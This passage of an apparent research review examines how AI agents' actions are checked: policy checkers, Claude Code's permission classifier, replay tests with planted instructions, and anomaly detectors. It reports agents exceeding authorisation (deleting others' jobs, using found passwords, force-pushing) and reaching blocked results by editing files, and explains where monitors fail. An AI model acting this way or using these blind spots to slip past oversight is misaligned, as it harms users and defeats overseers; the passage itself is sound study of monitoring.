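Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 5 acceptable ones, a precision of 98%. A simple comparison filter that looks for sensitive words and figures in outgoing text also raised 5 false alarms, but found only 122 of the violations. So the extra facts more than doubled the number of violations found without adding false alarms.

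The total of 304 includes runs on cases that the researchers had designed to be safe. Reading the runs changed 32 of the 600 labels. In 14 runs on risky cases, the model declined or otherwise avoided the violation, and in 18 runs on safe cases, it broke the policy in a way the researchers had not planned. Without this review, Wu and Gong would have counted a correct flag on any of those 18 runs as a false alarm.

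Under the corrected labels, Sentinel missed 24 of the 286 violations on risky cases (8%), but 13 of the 18 unplanned ones (72%). Eighteen runs is a small sample, but the difference is large, and it is to be expected when the same people wrote the checker and the test. An organisation that searches its own records partly hopes to find violations it did not anticipate, so the 72% miss rate may be the more relevant one.

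Sentinel asked for clarification in 10 of its 24 misses on risky cases. Wu and Gong did not count these requests as detections because they don't definitively stop the action. If the 10 requests count as flags, as escalations do, the total number of misses falls from 37 to 27. Counting clarification requests as flags could also produce more false alarms.

Sentinel gives the same verdict on an action before it runs as after. The verdict involves no randomness and depends only on the tool call, its arguments, the session so far and the map of the organisation. Wu and Gong confirmed this on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 runs, where a check of the finished record and a simulated live check gave the same verdict every time. The verdicts matched because the map, and so the facts behind each check, stayed the same throughout. The simulation also used calls that the models had already made, whereas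 in live use, blocking one call could change the calls that follow.

In practice, the map would have gaps. Wu and Gong simulated this by deleting people and documents from it at random, 50 times at each level. They started from a version of the test in which Sentinel found every violation, so the figures are not comparable with those above. With 90% of the entries left, Sentinel found 87% of violations on average, and with half left it found 52%. False alarms stayed at zero. An operator with a half-empty map would therefore see fewer flags and no other sign of trouble, and could easily mistake the drop in flags for good behaviour.

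### People and a classifier on the same commands

In some cases, the second judge differs from the first mainly in how carefully it examines the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people with a permission classifier, a model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. In auto mode, this classifier handles approvals instead of the user.

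Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

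Testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers decided first and the classifier reviewed their decisions later, the classifier would refuse 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved, or 88%. With the roles reversed, the testers would refuse only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%.

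The table also shows that the two judges tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Here the testers added very little, since requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Many of the 800 disagreements probably have more to do with attention than with judgment. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had already described. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result,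 because it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

All 1,053 commands were dangerous, so every refusal was correct. A program that refused everything would have scored 100%, with perfect precision. The experiment therefore measures how many dangerous commands each judge lets through, but not how many acceptable ones it would stop.

In ordinary use, that second figure largely determines the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a reviewer flags 9 of those 10 along with 1% of the acceptable actions. That makes 9 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so the precision is around 8%. If half of the actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would have a precision of about 99%. The 1,053 commands include no acceptable actions, so they can't be used to estimate how often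 Anthropic's classifier would wrongly flag one, or to calculate its precision.

### Close calls and ambiguous instructions

The same classifier did much worse in an independent test that contained both kinds of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete old branches of code, restart services or remove stored files. Each request involved targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, used a list of the authorised targets to label each action as acceptable or not.

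| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 89 | 115 | 204 |
| Blocked | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| Total | 111 | 142 | 253 |

The judge would have refused 115 of the 204 actions that went ahead, or 56%. The false negative rate was 81%, and the false positive rate was 20%.

Of the 49 actions the gate blocked, 27 (55%) were unacceptable, about the same share as among the actions it allowed. Across the whole set, then, the gate's decisions were almost no help in predicting whether an action was acceptable. The gate did distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable actions when the agent was cancelling jobs, blocking 15 of 32 unacceptable actions and only 6 of 57 acceptable ones. But it blocked 13 of 40 acceptable service restarts, partly because the agent kept retrying blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted again.

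In 93 of the 253 cases, the classifier never judged the action. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without asking the classifier, on the grounds that users can check those edits later through version control. Some files in the test listed running jobs or stored objects, so deleting a line had the same effect as running a deletion command. The judge found 51 of the 93 edits unacceptable. Agents often edited the files because they could not find the usual command, so such edits may be less common in normal use than in the test.

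But the unchecked edits explain less than half of the problem. The classifier examined the other 160 actions and allowed 111 of them. The judge would have refused 64 of those 111.

The same classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study but only 30% of the unacceptable actions it examined in the test by Ji and colleagues. The commands in Anthropic's study were obviously dangerous, whereas the actions in the other test were often unacceptable only because the target belonged to someone else. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results that the tools return, so it may have no way to find out who owns a job. The assistant that shared the HR file was in a similar position. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with those from ordinary use because they deliberately chose difficult cases. They also ran each request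 only once, in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment it protects.

The judge makes mistakes too. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Three of the six disagreements concerned edits with no clear target, and the other three concerned whether editing a file instead of using the proper command made an otherwise authorised action unacceptable. Ji and colleagues calculated that reversing all six labels would lower the false negative rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. However, this corrects only the labels that the person checked. At the same error rate, about 30 of all 253 labels would be wrong. Even if all 30 were acceptable actions that the gate had allowed, the number of allowed actions the judge would refuse would fall only from 115 to 85, which is still 42% of the allowed actions. The gate would still have let many unacceptable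 actions through, although the exact share is uncertain.

Ambiguity in the instructions is harder to correct for, because the researchers put it there on purpose. The requests range from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Under the answer key, both authorise cancelling the same job, but a careful person might ask before acting on the second. Other requests mention "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. Someone could fairly take this to mean everybody's jobs, but under the key only the user's own are authorised. Some of the 115 refusals may therefore come from a strict reading of a vague request.

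Vague wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because clearer commands did not reliably lower the false negative rate. The rate was 81% for the most explicit commands and 88% for the vaguest, and the lowest rate, 73%, was for a form in between.

People also disagree about what an instruction permits. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a separate benchmark of office tasks, three volunteers judged whether 106 changes that an agent might make were authorised. On 28 of them, there was no clear majority for yes or no. On the other 78, the majority matched the researchers' answer key 72 times. A reviewer can therefore be fairly accurate on actions that people agree about, but roughly a quarter of this sample had no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. That share may be different in everyday work, because the researchers picked the sample to cover different kinds of task.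 When a later review flags an action that people disagree about, the operator learns more about how unclear the instruction was than about the agent's behaviour.

### What a refused agent would have done next

A refusal in any of these experiments does not necessarily mean that a better gate would have prevented a harm. Hagverdiyev (2026) tested this more directly in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* by submitting an identical request under different policies.

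The experiment uses 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each one, a model working on a legitimate task reads content that contains a planted instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a report, and text that the model retrieves tells it to delete the file. The model then chooses its next request. The software freezes that request, including its target and details, and submits it four times, resetting the test environment each time. Unlike re-evaluating a log, this kind of replay carries out the action if the policy allows it, but only on artificial files and accounts.

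One of the four policies is a broad credential that permits any action. The other three permit only the actions and targets that the task needs. The first of these lists them in the credential, the second also requires proof that the sender holds a secret key, and the third leaves the decision to a separate policy program.

Hagverdiyev separates a bad choice by the model from a bad outcome. For a request *q* and a task *t*, let *C*(*q*, *t*) be 1 if the request falls outside what the task permits, and 0 otherwise. The harmful outcome under policy *p* is then

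*H*(*q*, *p*, *t*) = *C*(*q*, *t*) × *E*(*q*, *p*)

where *E* is 1 if the service carries out the request. Since the request is the same each time, *C* cannot change, and any difference in *H* must come from the policy. If the researchers had instead run the model afresh under each policy, it might have tried to delete the file in one run and only read it in another. The policies would then have seemed to differ even if they worked identically.

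Five small models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the planted text, and 2,054 of their requests fell outside the task. The broad credential let 1,649 of these through, and the three narrow policies let none through. The other 405 requests failed even under the broad credential, for reasons unrelated to permission. Counting all 2,054 refusals as prevented harms would overstate the benefit of the narrow policies by about a quarter. A log that records what the gate allowed but not whether the action worked can lead to the same error.

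The zero is unsurprising because the researcher wrote the list of permitted actions for every task and the software enforced it. Such a list also cannot catch every misuse. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and each payment was on the list. The models were much smaller than current commercial ones, which may make a different share of bad requests. The experiment is more useful for showing which comparisons a replay can support.

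The comparison has to stop once a policy refuses a request, because the model's next decision would respond to a different situation. The model would see an error message under a narrow policy, whereas under the broad credential it would see that the file is gone. Hagverdiyev therefore gave each refused model one more decision but excluded the results from the paired comparison.

Those results varied widely. With the permitted list in the credential, Mistral 7B continued safely after 83 of 154 refusals, or 54%, while Qwen3 4B did so after all 113. "Safely" means only that the model's next request was permitted and worked, or that it made no request, even if it had given up on the task. The other cases included invalid answers, and no model carried out a harmful action on this second attempt. However, the models had only one more attempt after each refusal, and an agent in real use may have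 many.

Refused agents often repeat the same action when given more attempts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a system that checks agents' tool calls against rules. In its tests, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or nearly two per action. When the refusal explained what was missing, such as a confirmation from the user, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions from which agents recovered, for example by getting the confirmation and making the call again, rose only from 5.5% to 9.1%. The wording of a refusal can therefore affect what an agent does next, but an action that was never refused has no such wording to examine.

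Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. But an agent can also reach the blocked result by another route. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the gate blocks a command that would cancel a colleague's job but allows an edit that removes the same job from the file. An operator who found only the command in an old log might conclude that a stricter gate would have saved the job, even though the agent could still have removed it by editing the file.

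The same uncertainty affects everything later in the log. Suppose a claims agent made ten payments in a row that a reviewer would now refuse. If a gate had refused the first one, the agent might have asked a senior reviewer and handled the other nine correctly, or it might have resubmitted all ten in smaller amounts. The log records only what the agent did after each payment succeeded, so the ten flags do not mean that a gate would have had ten payments to stop. The scripted cases of Bhadane and colleagues have the same limitation, because their proposals were written in advance, with no agent to react to a hold.

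To learn how an agent responds to refusals, researchers have to refuse one of its actions and let it continue. An organisation could restore the state of a case in a test environment, return a refusal instead of the recorded approval, and run the agent from that point many times. This would show how often the agent asks for help, tries again or looks for another way to do the task. It would not show what would have happened in the original case, because the same model can continue differently each time.

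## Detectors that look for unusual behaviour

A baseline detector compares actions only with past behaviour, so an organisation can use one without a written policy, but a flag then means only that the action was unusual.

### From past behaviour to a score

Someone first has to choose what to measure, such as the tools an agent calls, their targets, the amount of data, the time of day and the order of the calls. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends different measurements for different agents. It suggests measuring outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a customer-support agent, and commits and commands for a coding agent. Generic thresholds would cause false alarms or missed problems because the two agents have very different normal patterns.

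Suppose an agent exports customer records for a sales team, usually about 50 at a time. The detector looks at the last 200 exports and takes the base-10 logarithm of each size, because sizes like these tend to vary by proportion. The average is 1.7, which corresponds to 50 records, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The score for an export of *x* records is

*z* = (log₁₀ *x* − 1.7) / 0.1

An export of 60 records scores 0.8. One day the agent exports 50,000 records, which scores 30.

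The threshold determines how much ordinary work the detector flags. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) set it at the score that only a chosen share α of known good runs exceed. If the operator chooses 1% and the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, or 86 records. An agent that makes 200 ordinary exports a day would then cause about two false alarms daily.

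Combining several measurements can hide an unusual value in one of them. A common method is to square the scores, average them and take the square root. If the detector also scores the time, the target and the tool, and all three are exactly as usual, the score for an export of 50,000 records falls from 30 to 15, which is still extreme. But the score for an export of 100 records falls from 3, which is above the threshold for size alone, to 1.5, which might not be flagged. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, found that averaging across the steps of a run likewise made a wrong step hard to see. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this by giving each run the score of its most unusual step.

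An agent may also have more than one normal pattern. If it exports 50 records on most days and 50,000 at the end of each quarter, a single average describes neither job. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups normal runs into several patterns and measures how far a new run is from the nearest one. If an agent has little history, a detector can compare it with a group of agents. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs and directs people to actions that are unusually common in one group.

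### Rare but permitted, forbidden but routine

The export of 50,000 records might be part of a database migration that the responsible manager approved in writing. The detector correctly flags the export as unusual, since the agent has never done anything like it, but a reviewer who has seen the approval would accept it.

Now suppose the usual exports of 50 records include dates of birth, which company policy has never allowed to leave the customer database. Each export scores close to zero, but a reviewer applying the policy would refuse all 200. A threshold low enough to flag these exports would also flag nearly everything else the agent does.

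An allowed action and a forbidden one can look identical to a detector. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on company computers, includes "behavioural twins" in its tests. These run the same scripts as the agents, with the same processes, connections and timing, but contact an ordinary online service instead of a language model. A detector that measured only processes and timing could not tell the twins from the agents. Measuring the destination as well would help, but someone would still need to list the approved destinations.

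### When the forbidden action is part of the baseline

A detector treats everything in its history as normal unless someone removes the bad cases. Suppose nobody noticed that 10 of the 200 past exports were unauthorised, each containing 50,000 records. Those 10 raise the average logarithm to 1.85 and the standard deviation to about 0.66, so the next export of 50,000 records scores 4.3 instead of 30.

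That is still a high score, but the threshold has risen too. The 10 large exports make up 5% of the history, so a threshold that only 1% of past exports may exceed is now 50,000 records. The detector will not flag another export of that size, or one of 5,000 records. If only one of the 200 exports had been that large, the threshold would have stayed near 86 records and the detector would have flagged the next one.

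A detector that keeps learning can also start treating a gradual change as normal. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, which reduces false alarms. But suppose the agent's exports grow by 5% a day and the detector relearns from the latest 30 days. A typical export would never score above 2, and the exports would reach 50,000 records in less than five months.

Some contamination may do little harm. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detector remained useful when about 30% of the runs used to set the baseline were failures. But those failures varied, and a forbidden action that is repeated routinely could be harder to separate from normal work. An organisation can reduce the problem by re-evaluating the history first and leaving out any action the reviewer refuses, but this requires a policy, at least while the baseline is being set.

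### What experiments count as an anomaly

Recent experiments mostly test whether a detector can find runs that failed, contained a wrong step or were attacked. None of the labels described below records whether an organisation's policy allowed the action, so the error rates don't measure how well a detector finds actions that a later review would refuse.

Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 good runs of tool calls and planned steps. One part of the model learns which sequences fit which tasks. Another compresses each sequence into a short summary and tries to rebuild the steps from it, which it does poorly when their order is unusual. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into 836 good runs. The detector missed 9% of the altered runs, and 94% of its flags were correct. The test also included 1,000 unaltered runs, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about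 5% of them.

It also missed 14% of 3,802 attacked runs and 8% of 184 failed runs from other datasets. Those datasets contained no good runs, so they can't be used to measure the false positive rate. Accuracy was lower on runs of more than 10 steps, which the fixed-size summary captures less well.

The labels in the main test mark behaviour that is out of place. In one example, an agent changing a telecom customer's phone plans also searches for new apps and checks for scheduled tower maintenance. A reviewer would probably have no reason to refuse either step.

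*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that are further from policy. Half of its 63,484 runs are normal. In the other half, which were altered, the agent fails, wastes steps or continues when it should have stopped. A run counts as wasting steps if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. The detector found 82% of the altered runs, with a precision of 83%. It learned from both normal and altered runs, so it is a trained classifier and not a baseline detector.

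An agent can also complete a task badly. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 31,264 agent runs for problems such as ignoring errors or writing data before resolving an ambiguity. Of the 31,135 runs that completed their task, 2,904 (9.3%) had such a problem. These labels come closer to what a careful reviewer might object to, though they follow the researchers' own categories rather than an organisation's rules. Two people independently labelled 300 of the runs, and their final verdict matched the dataset's label on 280.

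Models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of the runs in a test set where only 14.8% had the label. A model trained on the dataset flagged 18.2% and found 81% of the labelled runs, so its precision was about 66%.

Naagarajan and Streif tested a true baseline detector, built only from successful runs. It reads the numbers inside the agent's model just before each action. An organisation that rents its model from another company usually cannot read these numbers. The study used 660 runs from simulated airline and retail customer service, and counted a run as failed if it left the database in the wrong state. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up on the task rather than taking a harmful action.

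They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their detector reached 0.787, but just counting the steps in a run reached 0.716. Much of the apparent performance on such tests could therefore come from run length. When they added a second set of runs and kept only failures without any tool error, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.624.

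### Testing on unfamiliar tools and tasks

A baseline is most useful if it still works when an agent gets new tools or different tasks. Many tests overstate how easy this is. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a detector on tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments in each call. It reached an AUROC of 0.898 when the test contained tasks from the training data, but only 0.640 when the tasks were new, because it had partly learned which tools went with which task. Including the content of calls and responses raised the AUROC on new tasks to 0.891. The labels here mark attacks, which mostly changed what passed through a tool, not which tools the agent used.

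Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned them in training. One detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. An organisation that gives its agents new tools could see a similar surge of flags even if the agents behaved no worse. Training the detectors with some tool names hidden mostly prevented the problem for the second one, whose false positive rate stayed below 8%.

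Researchers trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, although the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark. Some detectors had learned details of how the data was generated, such as fixed phrases in the planted attacks. All five learned from labelled attacks, so the result is not a direct test of detectors that learn only from good runs.

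Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1% for Skynet, which learns only from normal runs. But Abbasi and colleagues point out that the normal and abnormal runs in Skynet's tests came from different sources. A detector can do well on such a test by recognising the source, so the figure may not hold for a company whose good and bad runs come from the same agent. When bad runs are rare, most alarms can also be false even if the detector scores well in tests.

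### Two commercial detectors

The documentation of two products shows how differently companies use the word "anomaly". Neither page gives error rates.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's logs and execution traces, including the prompts and responses. The service covers only agents built and hosted with particular Google software. Statistical tools and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A further analysis then gives each one a verdict and a written explanation, after which the service can examine individual tool calls. Its categories are tool misuse, abuse of identity or privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources.

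The service runs outside the agent's live path, in what Google calls near real time, and sends its findings to a security dashboard. The page does not describe any way for it to stop an action. Because the first stage passes on only some sessions for a closer look, a forbidden but routine action may never reach the stage that could recognise it.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a detector that watches traffic between agents and the models they use. Administrators choose from built-in rules for leaks of personal data, privilege escalation and prompt injection, or describe their own in a prompt. If they select no rules, the software detects nothing. The page refers to anomalies but mentions no learned baseline of normal behaviour, so the product is closer to a reviewer than to a baseline detector.

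MuleSoft's detector flags activity in real time but does not block it. A person reviews the flags and can quarantine the agent, after which a separate policy cuts off its access to the model. By default, the detector waits an hour before repeating an alert for the same combination of agent, anomaly type and verdict. An agent that leaked data 40 times in that hour might therefore cause only one alert, which would make the number of alerts a poor measure of the number of leaks.

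Waiting for a person to contain an agent also takes time. AWS recommends revoking an agent's credentials automatically within minutes of a serious anomaly, after saving its state for investigators. This limits further damage but makes false alarms more disruptive, since the agent in the database move would lose its access halfway through an approved job.

### Looking for a reason instead

Hospitals faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, because staff can often open far more patient records than they need. Boxwala and colleagues (2011), in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records*, trained models on accesses that privacy officers had marked as suspicious or appropriate. The labels recorded a person's later judgment rather than how unusual the access was. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre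 searched the hospital's other data for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. This explained most accesses, leaving fewer for someone to investigate.

Checking for a recorded reason can give the opposite result from scoring rarity. A nurse who covers another ward for a night may open 30 records she has never seen before, which is unusual for her, but the staff rota explains it. A clerk who looks at a neighbour's record every Friday is following a regular pattern, but no appointment, referral or bill explains the access. Checking for reasons depends on complete data, because a doctor's access would seem unexplained if nobody had entered the emergency visit yet. It can also miss misuse, because a doctor with a genuine appointment may still open part of the record out of curiosity.

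For an agent, the reason might be a support ticket or a user's request. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on the benchmark where their transferred detectors had done no better than chance, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.93. The labels recorded whether an attacker had achieved a goal through the agent. Meta had already evaluated the monitor on this benchmark, so its score may be higher there than it would be elsewhere.

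The monitor's accuracy also depended on its underlying model and the data. Using Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 17% of the ordinary runs, and using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4%. But on the other benchmark, the Claude version flagged 31% of the runs that were not attacks, some of which were deliberately difficult cases.

A user's request also justifies an action less than a permission does. The assistant that shared the HR file with a new engineer did what the user had asked, so a monitor that compared the action only with the request would not flag it.

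### Choosing what to re-evaluate first

A reviewer rarely has time to judge every recorded action again, but a baseline score can rank the most unusual ones first. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for people to check, rather than to replace them. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of the detector's flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 10%. A reviewer can still work through a list like that, but automatically blocking the flagged runs would mostly stop good work.

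OpenClawBench gives a rough idea of how much it can help to review high-scoring runs first. Its risk scores count warning signs such as failed tools, changes to stored data and unresolved uncertainty, rather than measuring rarity. Among the runs that completed their task, 1,904 had a high score, and 1,765 of these had a labelled problem. A reviewer who checked only this 6% of the runs would find 61% of the problems. The other 1,139 problems were spread over the remaining 29,231 runs. The real benefit could be smaller, because the same scores helped guide the labelling.

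Ranking actions by rarity puts forbidden routines at the bottom of the list. Reviewing some randomly chosen actions as well can help catch them. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions each day and picks 20 of them at random. If a forbidden routine accounts for 5% of all actions, the random sample has a 64% chance of including at least one on any given day, and a 99% chance over five days. Once the reviewer refuses one, they can search the log for the same action to find the rest. The random sample also gives an estimate of how often the agent does something the reviewer would refuse, which the highest-scoring actions cannot provide.

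The review order also need not depend on rarity alone. A reviewer should probably see an unusual pending payment before a more unusual one that left the bank last month, because they can still stop the pending one. After a rule change, running the old records through the new rule finds the affected actions directly, whatever their scores.

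## What deployed systems have found in their own records

Anthropic, OpenAI and a university-led research team have each published results from judging what agents did in real work. Researchers planted few of the failures in these records, so the results reflect everyday use better than the experiments do. But real records don't label which actions were unacceptable. Someone has to decide that afterwards, and usually examines only a small part of the record.

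### What Anthropic's classifier judges

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the permission classifier. Anthropic explains that the software first allows a fixed list of read-only tools, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, and this exemption let through many unacceptable actions in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of a task.

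Users often write rules that would let commands bypass the classifier. By Anthropic's count, in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, so the commands still go to the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so the classifier also makes decisions for people who never chose auto mode.

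Anthropic hides the tools' results from the classifier because they may contain planted instructions, and it hides the agent's own comments because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on a set of real unwanted actions. A version that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest unwanted actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

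The classifier judges each action in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs; if it answers "block", it considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second stage can therefore overturn a block, but it doesn't review actions that the first stage allowed. When a block stands, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns the decision to the user.

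Subagents get two extra checks. Before a subagent starts, the classifier checks its assignment and can block it. Without this check, anything the subagent did would look authorised, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks its full history of actions, in case something it read while working misled it. If the classifier flags a problem, the software adds a warning before the results and passes them to the main agent.

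This last check is the part of auto mode closest to a retrospective flag, because the subagent has already acted. The warning doesn't undo any of those actions, and it goes to another model instead of a person. Anthropic's post gives error rates for the classifier's decisions on single actions, but not for this review of whole histories.

### False blocks and misses on real work

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. It ran the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

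| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 0.4% amounts to about 40 blocked calls in 10,000. It is a false positive rate only if all the blocked calls were acceptable, and Anthropic does not say how it established that. If an employee's agent attempted something dangerous and the classifier rightly blocked it, the block would be counted as a false positive. The sample also provides no information about unacceptable calls that the classifier allowed.

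Even a false-block rate this low can interrupt many sessions. If the classifier judges 26 calls in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, about 10% of such sessions will contain a block even when the agent does nothing wrong. The software company Gusto found a classifier block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that rate, so someone would have to review the blocked actions to learn how many of the blocks were useful.

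The 17% is based on much less data, only 52 actions. If the classifier missed 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 9 is inferred and may not be an actual count, because no whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6% (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged the results of several runs.

The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set omits any dangerous command that an employee approved without reading and nobody noticed afterwards. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier and the testers tended to miss the same commands, so commands that people overlook may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Its miss rate on all overeager actions could therefore be higher than 17%.

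Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads. A system usually does better on examples that guided its design than on new ones, so the 17% miss rate could be too low for this reason too. The miss rate also varies widely with the actions tested. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the organisation, 11% of the obviously dangerous commands in the tester study and 81% of the unacceptable actions in the stress test. The 81% includes file edits that skipped the classifier.

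The table's two rows suggest that a later review could start with the actions that the classifier's first stage flagged and its second stage released. These include more than half of the overeager actions that got through. An organisation that stored both stages' decisions could re-evaluate just the released actions, but on Anthropic's figures it would also have to look through about 810 harmless calls for every 10,000.

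### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The agent was about to delete something, change shared infrastructure or "force-push", which overwrites the history of shared code.

In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). This could include a force-push, but the user had not mentioned one. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

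A later reviewer could refuse these actions without any new fact or rule, just by reading the same words more strictly. The shared HR file in Wu and Gong's experiment was different because the checker needed information about who was allowed to read what. A map of the organisation would do little to help a classifier that already identifies a command as dangerous but misinterprets the user's sentence.

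The later reviewer could also be wrong. Some users who say "clean up the PR" do mean a force-push, and the record may not show whether a particular user did. A person's confirmation of the exact command and its target is firmer evidence for the reviewer than an earlier sentence about the same project. This is a practical reason to store approvals as Santos-Grueiro recommends, with each one linked to a specific action.

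### Grading flagged sessions again

Anthropic's second study covered customers instead of employees. In May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from a reversible change in the user's own workspace to permanent damage across a company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

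A severity of 7 or more meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Such harm occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which may be a tiny part of all use. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of them is 63 sessions with serious harm. If it flags 3,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% of them is 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If it flagged the same number in each mode, manual approval would have more than twice as many harmful sessions as auto mode. Anthropic's post does not give the number of sessions in either mode or the share flagged, so readers can't tell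 which case is closer to the truth.

The reason for a flag could also affect the comparison. If the pipeline tends to flag sessions because the classifier blocked something, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which the harm never happened. That would lower the group's percentage without making the unflagged sessions any safer.

The two groups of users probably also differed. Auto mode did not become the default until August, so most people using it in May and June had chosen it, or their employer had, and they may have given their agents different work. Auto mode sessions can also run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do damage in each one, so it might be fairer to compare harms per action.

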